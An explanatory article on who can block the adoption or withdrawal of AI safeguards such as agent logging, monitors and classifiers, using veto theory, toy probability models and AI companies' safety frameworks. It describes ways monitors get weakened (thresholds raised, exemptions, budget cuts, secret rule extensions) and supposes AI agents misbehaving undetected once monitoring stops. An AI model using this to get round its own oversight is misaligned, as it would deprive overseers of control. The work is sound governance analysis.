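# Vetoes over Adopting and Withdrawing AI Safeguards

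## What a safeguard is and who can block its adoption or withdrawal

In AI governance, a safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from an AI system. Examples include monitors that track the system's behaviour, classifiers that block dangerous content, limits on access, security controls, and binding rules to pause development. After a safeguard is adopted, it may be weakened or removed. The people who can block its adoption are often not the people who can block its removal, and in some organisations nobody can block its removal.

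Suppose a company's engineers hand work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing code or sending email. The security team wants to log everything the agents do and scan the logs for signs of trouble. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists logging and the flagging of abnormal activity among the steps a developer can take against risky behaviour. But the logs also show what each engineer asked for, and when, so a manager could use them to grade staff. The staff representatives can therefore refuse the logging, much as a German works council (an elected staff body) can ask a labour court to hold up an AI monitoring tool, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). They bargain for some months and then consent. A year later, the manager who runs the agent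 platform finds the scanner expensive and its false alarms tiresome, and switches off both the scanner and the logs, which requires nobody else's agreement.

### Releasing, adopting, withdrawing

The company has made three separate decisions that everyday terms don't clearly distinguish. "Rollout" can mean giving the agents to the engineers or turning on the logger, and "rollback" is equally ambiguous. Release is the decision to make a model available, whether to the public or, as here, to people inside the company. Adoption is the decision to put a safeguard in place. Withdrawal is the decision to switch off, weaken or narrow an existing safeguard, or to let it lapse.

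On an organisation chart, withdrawing the logging looks like a change of settings. In its effect on risk it is closer to a release. The company ends up with agents at work and no record of what they do, which is roughly where it would have stood had it released them without logging in the first place. (Only roughly: a year's experience with the agents is worth something, and a scanner whose alarms nobody reads was perhaps not lowering the risk by much.)

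### Who can block what

A veto is the power to stop a decision by refusing consent. Applied to the example, the possible arrangements look like this:

| Pattern | Release of the agents | Adoption of the logging | Withdrawal of the logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption-only veto | No veto | Staff representatives can block it | Nobody can block it |
| Withdrawal-only veto | No veto | Nobody can block it | A safety officer can block it |
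| Two-way veto | No veto | A joint committee can block it | The same committee can block it |
| Reviewed release, unreviewed withdrawal | A review board must approve first | The board relies on the logging when it approves | The manager acts without going back to the board |

An adoption-only veto usually protects the people the safeguard burdens, here the engineers whose work it exposes. That burden is real, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad monitoring of how people use AI models could turn into surveillance of legitimate activity. The representatives' veto is therefore not unreasonable in itself. But the people the logging protects, such as the company's customers, have no matching power to block its withdrawal.

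Letting the staff representatives also block the switch-off would not help much, because they never liked the logging and would probably let the manager turn it off. A veto protects a safeguard only if its holder wants to keep the safeguard, which is why the withdrawal-only row lists a safety officer.

US drug rules already contain half of that row. If there is sufficient evidence that a drug causes a harm, its manufacturer can add or strengthen a warning on the label without waiting for the Food and Drug Administration to approve the change (FDA 2008).

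In the bottom row, the board can veto only the release of the agents. It approved them with monitoring in place, but the manager can end the monitoring alone, and the agents would then be running without a condition they had when the board approved them.

### How strong a say

People without a veto can still have some say. From strongest to weakest, and applied to the manager's plan to stop the logging:

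1. Veto: the safety officer refuses, and the logging stays on.
2. Approval after consultation: the manager needs a senior executive's approval, and the executive must hear the safety officer first but can overrule the objection.
3. Consultation: the manager must hear the safety officer and then decides alone.
4. Notice: the manager tells the safety officer shortly before the switch-off, or at the moment of it.
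5. Later disclosure: the safety officer learns of it afterwards, perhaps with reasons attached.

The largest drop in power on the list comes right after the veto. The CHRO Association's guide for employers, *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), describes staff representatives there as holding "a veto, not just a voice". The powers lower on the list give only a voice. Still, approval and consultation can both serve as prior review, an examination that must finish before the decision takes effect, so they at least delay the decision. Notice does so only if it comes early enough for somebody to object.

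Regulators mix these forms according to the stakes. In 1999 the FDA described three channels for changes in how a company makes a drug. The company needed the agency's approval before making changes with a significant potential to affect safety or effectiveness. It could make changes with less potential if it notified the agency at the same time, and it listed changes with minimal potential in an annual report. A single body can also hold several forms at once. Under version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose its directors, can approve the choice of external reviewers, request a review, and receive regular briefings as a right. Saying that a body "has a role" in safety therefore explains very little without specifying which decision the role applies to and how far down the list it is.

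### Ways to withdraw a safeguard

The manager in the example used the bluntest method. There are at least five others, and some of them barely look like decisions.

- Switching it off. The manager disables the logger. Some security controls exist to prevent this kind of solo act: Anthropic lists two-party authorization, under which one person cannot act alone, among the measures that protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
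- Changing a threshold. The scanner raises an alarm when an action scores above 50 on a scale of suspicion. Someone moves the line to 90. The scanner still runs, and most of the alarms stop.
- Exempting some users. The research team asks for agents without logging, because the logs slow its work, and gets them. Requests like this are routine. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account by an Anthropic employee of how the company's safety policy works in practice, mentions the job of ruling on customers who want exemptions from its blocking classifiers.
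- Rewriting the rule that requires it. "Log all agent actions" becomes "log agent actions where appropriate". The logger may run on for months, but nobody has to keep it running.
- Letting it expire. The staff representatives agreed to twelve months of logging, and in the thirteenth month nobody has asked for more.
- Not renewing its budget. The company keeps the logs but lets go of the two analysts who read the alarms.

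Under an adoption-only veto, if consent to a safeguard expires every year, each renewal is a new adoption that the representatives can refuse. Keeping the safeguard therefore requires their consent every year, while going without it never does. A rule that forbids "removing" the logging without review also does not cover a budget cut that ends it, because no one ever decides to remove the logging.

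Rewriting takes the most forms. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI developers change their published safety commitments, Zhu (2026) counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the developer must disclose, or the consequence that follows. A change of actor is easy to underrate because every other word can stay the same. If the platform team takes over reading alarms from the security team, the platform's manager then supervises the people who check that platform.

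Rewriting a rule does not prove that a developer's practice has changed. Stelling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the public text, or the reverse.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to keep safeguards on

Most of the rules that get rewritten are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they assess severe risks from their models and which safeguards they will apply. Their names include Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. Zhu finds that each one sets thresholds of dangerous capability, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and specifies a consequence if it has. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had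 published such a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

A framework's core is a conditional commitment. Karnofsky, who helped develop the format before joining Anthropic, states it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model "has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", and the developer delays release or further development until they are. His example is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and may store its weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release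 the model, or even keep it. Because tests are imprecise, the developer can also act early, when the capability seems near.

The invented company could write a more modest version that requires it to log every action its agents take and run a scanner on the log if the agents can do a day's engineering work unsupervised.

Read literally, the formula requires the safeguard for as long as the model is in use, because a released model does not ordinarily lose the capability that met the threshold. But the developer also owns the text and can revise X, Y, or the word "must".

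Release decisions rely heavily on the literal reading. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), frameworks commonly include a test of the model's capabilities, followed by an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case once the safeguards are on. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant that could do serious harm if misused. Its safeguards include training to refuse harmful requests, identity checks, classifiers on inputs and outputs, and account bans. The developer pays testers to get around these safeguards and measures how long they need. It then estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter, and from that how much harm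 to expect. The expected harm must stay below a threshold, T.

Two of the claims supporting the conclusion bear on withdrawal. Claim C2 is that if the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its procedures, the risk from the assistant stays below T. Claim C3 supplies the condition that the safeguards will stay in place and effective for as long as the assistant is deployed. Withdrawing the output classifier makes C3 false. The risk may still be below T, but there is no longer an argument that it is.

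Clymer and colleagues require the developer to be able to correct a rising risk within a month (an arbitrary placeholder), and the estimate has to cover the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. This one-month allowance suits a breakdown, which the developer notices and repairs, but a deliberate withdrawal has no planned repair. The same tests might make a withdrawal fairly easy to review, however. The developer measures account bans separately from the other safeguards, so anyone who wanted to drop the bans would start with an estimate of what they contribute.

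Two later works on safety cases argue along similar lines. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that each change to a system can invalidate earlier evidence, and that one remedy is to compare the risk of the new configuration with that of the old. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) calls for explicit conditions under which a case no longer holds and a list of events that trigger a reassessment, such as model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment and new intelligence about threats. Its examples do not include withdrawing a safeguard, though that would also change the remaining risk.

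### Should leaving be as hard as entering?

People disagree about whether withdrawing a safeguard should face the same review as adopting it did, or as releasing the model did. The argument for matching the release review follows from the reasoning behind safety cases. If the board had to examine the agents because of the risk that remained with the logging on, it is hard to see why it should not examine a later rise in that risk. But a company adjusts filters and thresholds constantly, and a board that had to treat every adjustment as a release would soon stop reading the submissions. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, only "material updates" to a safety case go back for review. That is sensible, but someone other than the manager who wants the change should judge what is material.

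Others would make withdrawal harder than adoption, because they worry that the pressure to loosen a safeguard peaks just when it becomes a burden. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, argues for a norm against substantially weakening a policy right as it comes to apply, because outsiders then have no time to understand the change and respond. Greenblatt accepts that a reasonable company might sometimes do this anyway, but considers it somewhat bad by default. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, goes further and argues that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not committed to anything. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), which discusses AI systems that modify themselves, holds that changes to the parts that evaluate the system need approval from an authority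 that the change cannot alter or replace. Applying this to a platform manager is only an analogy, but the manager did switch off what would have recorded the consequences.

The case for making these rules easier to change is that developers write them before they understand the risks, so some of the rules will be wrong. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Greenblatt, notes that a company may see more clearly as the decision approaches and judge, without any bias, that a lower bar would be enough. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes a related view, that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, with no presumption against change: "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons".

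That is an argument against extra hurdles for withdrawal, but it leaves open whether withdrawal should face fewer hurdles than adoption. It also assumes that somebody can tell good reasons from bad ones, which is often impossible from outside. Stelling and colleagues found it difficult to distinguish adaptation from weakening when developers gave no change log or rationale. The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Part of Greenblatt's objection was that nobody had explained the timing of the change, and by the end of the exchange Cotton-Barratt was suggesting a public comment period, even a short one, before a change takes effect.

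They still disagree about how making safeguards hard to withdraw affects their adoption. Karnofsky reports that the original design would have been "far less ambitious" if it had been clear that people would treat any later loosening as dishonourable. The manager in the example might reason the same way and never propose the logging. If that reaction is common, strict review of withdrawals deters people from adopting some safeguards, and nobody can count these because they leave no trace.

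## What formal models predict when only one direction can be blocked

Nobody can count the safeguards that companies never propose, so part of the case for or against strict withdrawal review has to rest on models. Political scientists and economists developed the useful ones to study parliaments, investment projects, wilderness, and hiring and firing. Working through these models with a few invented numbers shows fairly precisely what a one-way veto does and which assumptions the result depends on.

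### From stability to drift

The standard theory of vetoes comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Each veto player accepts only changes that it prefers to the status quo, so a change can pass only if all of them prefer it. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that can pass but never enlarge it. The status quo therefore tends to be harder to change when there are more veto players or when their views are further apart.

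In Tsebelis's European example, removing vetoes made change easier. Before 1987 the governments in the Council of Ministers, the European Union's main lawmaking body, decided unanimously in practice, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act then introduced decisions by qualified majority, and within five years the governments had passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market. Whether people should welcome stability depends on whether they like the status quo. Tsebelis calls this a tautology and is surprised by how often people ignore it.

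In that example, the same governments have to agree to change the law in either direction. An adoption-only veto makes a safeguard hard to adopt but easy to withdraw, so the company drifts towards having no safeguard and spends most of its time without one, even if nobody is aiming for that.

A model with two states, on and off, gives a rough estimate of the drift. Suppose somebody proposes adopting the safeguard every year it is off and withdrawing it every year it is on. Each reviewer consents with probability 0.7, independently of the other reviewers and of earlier years. If three reviewers must all consent, a proposal passes with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Let a be the yearly chance that a proposed adoption passes, w the yearly chance that a proposed withdrawal passes, and s the long-run share of time the safeguard is on. Over a long period the safeguard is adopted as often as it is withdrawn,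 so (1 − s)a = sw, which gives s = a/(a + w).

| Consents needed to adopt | Consents needed to withdraw | Share of time in place | Average stretch in place | Average stretch without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 26% | 1 year | 2.9 years |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |

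The top row is the veto over adoption only. Requiring three consents each way gives the same 50% as requiring one each way, but the safeguard is adopted or withdrawn half as often. This slower switching is the stability in Tsebelis's theory, and it comes from the number of vetoes. The drift comes from the imbalance between vetoes over adoption and vetoes over withdrawal.

How well these results apply to a real company depends on the assumptions. People may propose withdrawals less often than adoptions, for instance. Requiring two extra consents multiplies a proposal's chance of passing by 0.49. If somebody proposes a withdrawal only every other year, that roughly offsets the effect of the two missing reviewers, and the safeguard is again in place about half the time. An adoption-only veto does little damage to a safeguard that nobody is keen to remove, but far more to one that costs a manager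 money every month.

Using 0.7 for everyone in both directions is also artificial, because reviewers have opinions about the safeguard. A reviewer who dislikes it might consent to adoption with probability 0.3 but to withdrawal with probability 0.9. If one such reviewer holds a two-way veto, the safeguard is in place 25% of the time. If three do, that falls to about 4%. Three reviewers with the opposite leaning would keep it in place 96% of the time. A two-way veto therefore magnifies its holders' shared preference, even though it applies equally to adoption and withdrawal, and the effect grows with the number of like-minded holders.

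Correlation among reviewers weakens the effect in every row of the table where the two requirements differ. If the three reviewers always reach the same opinion, because they answer to the same executive or read the same memo, three consents are no harder to get than one, and every arrangement that requires at least one consent each way gives 50%. If they share an opinion half the time and judge independently otherwise, requiring three consents to adopt and one to withdraw gives 43% instead of 33%. Under Tsebelis's related absorption rule, a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing veto players adds no constraint, since it accepts any change that they all accept. So a company that wants three real checks on withdrawal needs reviewers who disagree in relevant ways, which it cannot confirm by counting signatures.

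Real one-way rules do not always have the lasting effect that the arithmetic implies. Some US states require a supermajority of the legislature to raise taxes. LSE (2019), an article on a London School of Economics blog, traces state taxes per $1,000 of personal income under such rules. The tax burden fell at first, and after about 12 years it slowly returned to its original level. The data did not support the explanation that states had raised fees instead. Legislators evidently found some other way to adapt, or the pressure for revenue eventually overcame the rule. Either would be a reason not to treat the 33% as a forecast.

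*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting researchers and affected communities block military uses of AI research. Its toy model assumes that restraint stays at whatever level the veto enforces and that nobody can later withdraw it, so the model does not address vetoes over withdrawal.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Having a safeguard in place 67% of the time is better than having it in place 33% of the time only if the safeguard does some good. Whether extra reviewers help therefore depends on whether they can tell a harmful withdrawal from a harmless one.

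Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied organisations whose members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. Suppose each of two reviewers independently approves a certain project with probability p. If the reviewers sit in series, so that both must approve, the project passes with probability p². If either approval is enough, it passes with probability p(2 − p), because a project that one reviewer rejects can still be approved by the other. An organisation that requires both approvals therefore rejects more good projects as well as more bad ones.

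A proposal to withdraw a safeguard can take the place of the project. Say a reviewer passes 80% of harmless withdrawals and 30% of harmful ones. The possible arrangements then perform as follows, still assuming independence:

| Who must approve the withdrawal | Harmless withdrawals that pass | Harmful withdrawals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% |
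| Both of two | 64% | 9% |
| All of three | 51% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 22% |
| Any four of five | 74% | 3% |

Suppose 20 of 100 proposals to withdraw safeguards are harmful. A single reviewer passes 64 of the 80 harmless ones and 6 of the harmful ones. Requiring a second reviewer's approval as well stops 4.2 more harmful withdrawals and 12.8 more harmless ones, a ratio of about 1 to 3. Even ignoring the reviewer's time, the second review is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful withdrawal does more than about three times as much harm as a harmless one does good. A control that prevents the theft of model weights would easily meet this test, but a filter against swearing probably would not.

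A third reviewer in series is harder to justify, because that reviewer stops only 1.3 further harmful withdrawals and 10.2 harmless ones. The harm from a harmful withdrawal therefore has to be about eight times the gain from a harmless one. The share of proposals that are harmful matters just as much. If only 5 in 100 are harmful, even a second reviewer is justified only when this ratio is above 14, but if half are harmful, a ratio of 0.8 is enough. Part of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Karnofsky about loosening safety policies is probably about this share. A second reviewer will seem wasteful to somebody who thinks most revisions correct a mistake, but not to somebody who thinks companies mostly loosen rules when the rules become burdensome.

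Sah and Stiglitz reach the same condition by looking at split verdicts. A project should go ahead if both reviewers approve it and should not if both reject it, and the arrangements differ only when the reviewers disagree. In those cases, the project is always rejected if both approvals are required and always goes ahead if either is enough. The second rule is roughly what happens in a company where a manager who gets a no from one director can ask another.

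In the table, a committee that requires approval from any two of its three reviewers passes more harmless withdrawals and fewer harmful ones than a single reviewer does. Requiring any four of five does better than two in series on both counts, but it needs three more people. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses which committee size and required level of consensus work best when each evaluation has a cost. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), from the same line of research, claims that, if cost were no obstacle, an organisation with enough suitably arranged reviewers could decide perfectly however fallible they are, provided their judgments are better than random.

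That is true only if the reviewers judge for themselves. If the second reviewer reads the first one's conclusion and agrees, the pair passes 80% of harmless withdrawals and 30% of harmful ones, exactly like a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz also find that reviewers in series apply a lower standard than reviewers who can each approve alone, since each knows that the other will check. If adding a second reviewer makes both relax, so that each passes 90% of harmless withdrawals and 50% of harmful ones, together they pass 81% and 25%, barely different from one careful reviewer.

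These adjustments can reverse the ranking. With fixed error rates, series review performs better relative to the alternative as the share of bad projects rises. But Sah and Stiglitz also analyze a case with equal gains and losses in which reviewers set their own approval standards. In that case, letting either reviewer approve gives better results when most projects are bad, because each reviewer becomes stricter and good projects still get a second chance. The case for requiring two signatures on a withdrawal thus depends on how the signers will behave, which written rules can't determine.

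The wording of the rule also matters. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, "every reviewer must approve" and "any reviewer may veto" are equivalent if coordination takes no time or effort. In an office it takes both, and a reviewer may miss the email about withdrawing a safeguard. The missed email delays the withdrawal under the approval rule but lets it go ahead under the veto rule.

### Harm that nobody can undo

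The ratio test weighs the losses from harmful withdrawals against the gains from harmless ones. This works less well for harms that can't be undone. For example, if someone copies a model's weights while a security control is off, restoring the control does not retrieve them.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this kind of choice for wilderness. Developing the land is irreversible, while preserving it leaves both options open, and the planner may later learn what the wilderness is worth. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, that a planner who ignores future learning will miss. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible step.

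Suppose a security control costs 1 a year and the company is planning for two years. There is a 10% chance that an attacker is waiting for the control to be withdrawn, in which case withdrawing it in either year causes a permanent loss of 15. Withdrawing it now saves 2 and has an expected loss of 1.5, for an expected gain of 0.5 over keeping it both years. If another year of operation would reveal whether the attacker exists, the company does better to keep the control for the first year and withdraw it only if there is no attacker. This has a 90% chance of saving 1, so the expected gain is 0.9.

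Waiting is better here only because the company learns something. If the extra year revealed nothing, the company would do better to withdraw at once. Quasi-option value captures the value of learning conditional on preservation, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. If someone argues for caution but cannot say what the company expects to learn, quasi-option value does not support the argument, though the argument may have other merits.

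The argument is stronger for a monitor than for wilderness, because the monitor itself produces the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agents are misbehaving in some serious way, and the monitor would catch it within a year with probability 0.8. If the monitor catches nothing that year, the chance falls to about 2%, and withdrawal starts to look reasonable. If the monitor is off and staff would notice the same misbehaviour by accident with probability 0.05, a year in which they notice nothing lowers the chance only to 9.5%. The manager who switched the monitor off can truthfully report that staff have noticed no problems since, but this is very weak evidence that the agents are behaving well.

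This adds to the drift. The people who must consent to restoring the monitor have little information, so they may be less willing to agree. If each reviewer's chance of consenting to adoption falls from 0.7 to 0.5, a rule requiring three consents to adopt and one to withdraw keeps the monitor in place only 15% of the time.

Sometimes, however, the only way to learn what a safeguard does is to remove it from a small part of the system and watch, because a classifier that blocks every dangerous request provides no evidence of what would have happened without it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model an activity whose side effects become clearer only after it starts, by which time it is costly to undo. They work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to re-evaluate it. If the activity is the withdrawal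 of a safeguard, their result suggests that promising to review the decision later is not always better than deciding once at the start.

Irreversibility can also be an argument against strict withdrawal review. If a company can almost never drop a safeguard after adopting it, adoption becomes the step that is hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning then favours waiting before adopting any safeguard.

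### Does a hard exit deter entry?

A simple rule shows when strict withdrawal review should deter a company from adopting a safeguard, as Karnofsky describes. Let u be the chance that the safeguard proves useful, B its benefit to the company if it does, K the cost of adopting it, and R the cost of getting a withdrawal approved if it proves useless. The company gains by adopting the safeguard if uB exceeds K + (1 − u)R.

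With u = 0.6, B = 10 and K = 5, the expected benefit is 6. Adoption costs 5, which leaves 1 to cover a 40% chance of having to pay R. If R exceeds 2.5, the company does not adopt the safeguard, and the public loses a safeguard that had a 60% chance of working. If the company is 90% sure that the safeguard is useful, the limit on R rises to 40. Strict withdrawal review therefore mostly deters experimental safeguards, which is a serious drawback in AI, where most safeguards are fairly new.

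The rule leaves out factors that can make adoption less or more likely. B includes only the company's own gains. If half the benefit of 10 goes to outsiders, the company expects to gain 3 from a safeguard that costs it 5, so it will not adopt it even when withdrawal is free. The rule also assumes that the company always pays R to remove a useless safeguard, but it could keep the safeguard instead. If keeping it costs 2, the company never loses more than 2 on a failed safeguard, and in the example it adopts however high R is.

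Labour economists have studied the same trade-off for decades, because a law that makes firing expensive might also discourage hiring. Lazear (1990), in *Job Security Provisions and Employment*, argued that such laws help existing workers keep their jobs but make new workers less likely to be hired. In European data, compulsory severance pay appeared to reduce employment overall. The deterrence objection is nearly the same argument, applied to safeguards instead of workers.

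Bentolila and Bertola (1990) reached a different conclusion in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, which models how firms choose the size of their workforce. In their model, firing costs reduce firing more than they reduce hiring, and average long-run employment rises slightly. The adoption rule shows why this can happen. A company deciding whether to adopt a safeguard multiplies R by the chance that it will ever incur it, which is 40% in the example, whereas a company deciding whether to withdraw one faces all of R immediately.

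Later evidence supports Bentolila and Bertola more than Lazear. *What Have We Learned About The Employment Effects of Severance Pay?* extended Lazear's data to later years and added other features of labour markets, such as collective bargaining. It found some support for the claim that severance pay raises unemployment, but no real sign of harm to three other measures of employment. Hiring is still only an analogy for adopting safeguards. A firm with orders to fill has to hire somebody, but an AI company can often release a model without the extra monitor. Making safeguards hard to withdraw may therefore deter companies from adopting them more than making workers hard to fire deters hiring.

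In the two-state model, when adoption needs three consents, raising the requirement for withdrawal from one consent to three increases the share of time the safeguard is in place from 33% to 50%. To cancel that gain, the stricter rule would have to cut proposals for adoption by about half. The objection that such a rule deters proposals therefore depends on a fairly large effect, unless the safeguards it deters are also the most valuable ones.

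### Measures that pile up

When a company keeps a useless safeguard because removing it is too much trouble, the result is what safety researchers call "safety clutter". Rae and colleagues used the term in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work any safer. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, recounts the two asymmetries that Rae's group identified. First, safety tasks are easier to add than to remove. Second, accidents or outside pressure often prompt additions, while occasions to look for unnecessary tasks are rare.

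Both asymmetries are the reverse of an adoption-only veto. In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, the safety researcher Mohammed Ibrahim Shire says the organisations his group studied required no evidence for adding a safety activity but strong evidence for removing one. He calls the outcome a "ratchet effect". In the two-state model, it corresponds to requiring one consent to adopt a measure and three to withdraw it. If a company applies that rule to 100 useless measures, about 67 will be in place at any time.

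Besides wasting money, clutter such as forms and meetings takes attention away from the few controls that prevent deaths, and a complete set of paperwork can make people feel safer than they are. Raheemy and colleagues studied clutter in construction through three focus groups with experienced safety staff and observation at 11 working sites. They acknowledge that researchers need more evidence to claim that clutter directly causes serious injuries. They also warn that clearing it out too broadly may weaken protections that work.

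Their taxonomy helps with that risk by separating efforts that inherently have little value from otherwise useful ones that have become clutter through poor design, delivery or use. The noisy scanner on the AI agents would belong to the second group, so its false alarms are a good reason to improve it but a poor reason to switch off the logs.

Whether safeguards at an AI company tend to accumulate or erode is an empirical question, and construction is an uncertain guide to it. Builders have clients, inspectors and investigators who demand more safety work after an accident. An AI company that writes its own rules and loses customers whenever a safeguard raises a false alarm may well face more pressure to remove safeguards than to add them.

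### Easier exits for some safeguards

Supporters of strict review can limit clutter and deterrence in several ways without letting managers remove safeguards at will. One is a trial period, which sets R to zero for a while. The company that is 60% sure of a safeguard can then adopt it even if withdrawal will later cost 10, because it finds out during the trial whether the safeguard works and can withdraw it at no cost if it doesn't. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) studies a similar sequence, in which costly experiments come before an activity and learning continues while the activity remains in place.

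How well a trial works depends on what the company has to learn. A month is long enough to count a monitor's false alarms but far too short to judge whether the agents ever do something rare and serious. If the monitor had an 80% chance of catching such misbehaviour within a year in agents prone to it, a month without a detection would lower a 10% estimate that the agents are prone to it only to about 9%. Managers also have a reason to keep everything on trial forever, so the trial needs an end date that they cannot extend by themselves.

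Expiry dates deal with clutter more directly, since they create a regular occasion for removing things, which Rae's group found was missing. Their effect on protection depends almost entirely on the default. If a safeguard lapses every year unless three reviewers all renew it, and each consents with probability 0.7, it is in place 34% of the time, no better than when one reviewer can approve its withdrawal. If it continues after the review date unless all three agree to end it, it is in place 50% of the time, and people still have to look at it once a year.

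The remaining option is to scale the review to the stakes. On the earlier figures, a second reviewer is worth having when a harmful withdrawal does three times as much harm as a harmless one does good, and a third when it does eight times as much. A company could let one person approve changes to a minor filter, but require the board that made a release decision to review any change to a safeguard that supported it. The FDA's three channels for changes in drug manufacturing follow this principle, and some nuclear and aviation rules resemble it. Scaling also makes withdrawal hardest where that difficulty least discourages adoption, provided the company is most sure about the safeguards with the highest stakes. It may be less sure about new protections against severe risks, and for those a trial period followed by strict review looks better than either alone.

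### When nobody agrees

Any rule that requires consent also needs a default for when the parties cannot agree. Companies rarely write one down, and usually the AI system just keeps running. The most detailed treatment of this problem is *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). It considers how states could govern AI through a tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip that enforces rules about what the chip may compute.

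In the basic design, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules. Each ruleset expires after a set period, for example three months, and the chip locks down if the owner has not installed a new one by then. If the approvers cannot all agree on a new ruleset, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

Requiring every signature lets each approver block both new restrictions and the loosening of existing ones. This protects against abuse, but Aarne and Petrie point out a drawback. A new restriction can pass only if the most risk-tolerant approver accepts it, and a larger group will usually include someone more risk-tolerant. Loosening a rule likewise requires the agreement of the most cautious approver. Unanimity therefore favours the rules already in force, as in Tsebelis's theory, unless the expiry date changes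 which rules count as already in force.

The expiry date does change it, and creates a hostage problem. If every chip locks down when talks fail, an approver can demand concessions in return for a signature. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everybody else's. Letting a majority of approvers extend the existing ruleset reduces this danger. If three approvers each consent independently with probability 0.7, a new ruleset that needs all three signatures fails about two times in three, but an extension that needs only two fails about one time in five.

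Extension has its own weakness if it requires too few signatures. After all the approvers agree to a stricter ruleset, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old one and keep using it in some of its data centres, which would amount to a secret withdrawal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove remotely which version they run and refuse to return to an older one, though a state could avoid checks on some of its chips by claiming they were lost in transit.

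An alternative to unanimity is to let k out of n votes change the rules, for example four out of five. No single state can then hold the others hostage by blocking a change, but four states could hold the fifth hostage by passing a ruleset that throttles the chips it relies on. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to bargain for something close to a veto.

They propose a baseline ruleset to address some of these problems. When the current rules expire without a successor, the chip falls back to a fixed, more restrictive set of rules instead of locking down. The baseline, which they compare to a bill of rights, would always permit computation at a small enough scale. This makes failure to agree more bearable, so a state can more easily accept a system in which others can outvote it. However, they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely,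 and they expect a baseline to be technically very hard to build into early versions.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet that allows rules only to become more permissive. One way to create it is to make updates optional, because chip owners will then install only those that give them more options. In effect, the owners hold an adoption-only veto over restrictions. Aarne and Petrie consider this unreasonable in many cases, since it prevents anyone from adding restrictions when new evidence of danger appears. They can imagine it working if the first ruleset is very strict, perhaps after a major incident, and the approvers then allow more types of computation one at a time.

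The company with the AI agents could adopt a version of the baseline without any special hardware. If the logging agreement expires, the agents keep working but lose permission to send email or change live systems until there is a new agreement. This gives the manager a reason to negotiate before the expiry date, which the manager lacks when the agents can carry on unlogged. The staff representatives also gain bargaining power because a refusal now slows the whole platform, and they gain more when the baseline is more restrictive. They can use a baseline that is too harsh to extract concessions unrelated to monitoring, but the manager can let the agreement lapse with little disruption if the baseline is too mild.

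## Who decides in AI companies: safety frameworks and board powers

AI companies' published frameworks contain nothing as detailed as that baseline. They describe at some length how the company decides to release a model, but much more briefly how it may later loosen a safeguard. The table gives six developers' answers to the same four questions. Each row is dated because companies revise their frameworks often, and the last four rows describe frameworks from 2025.

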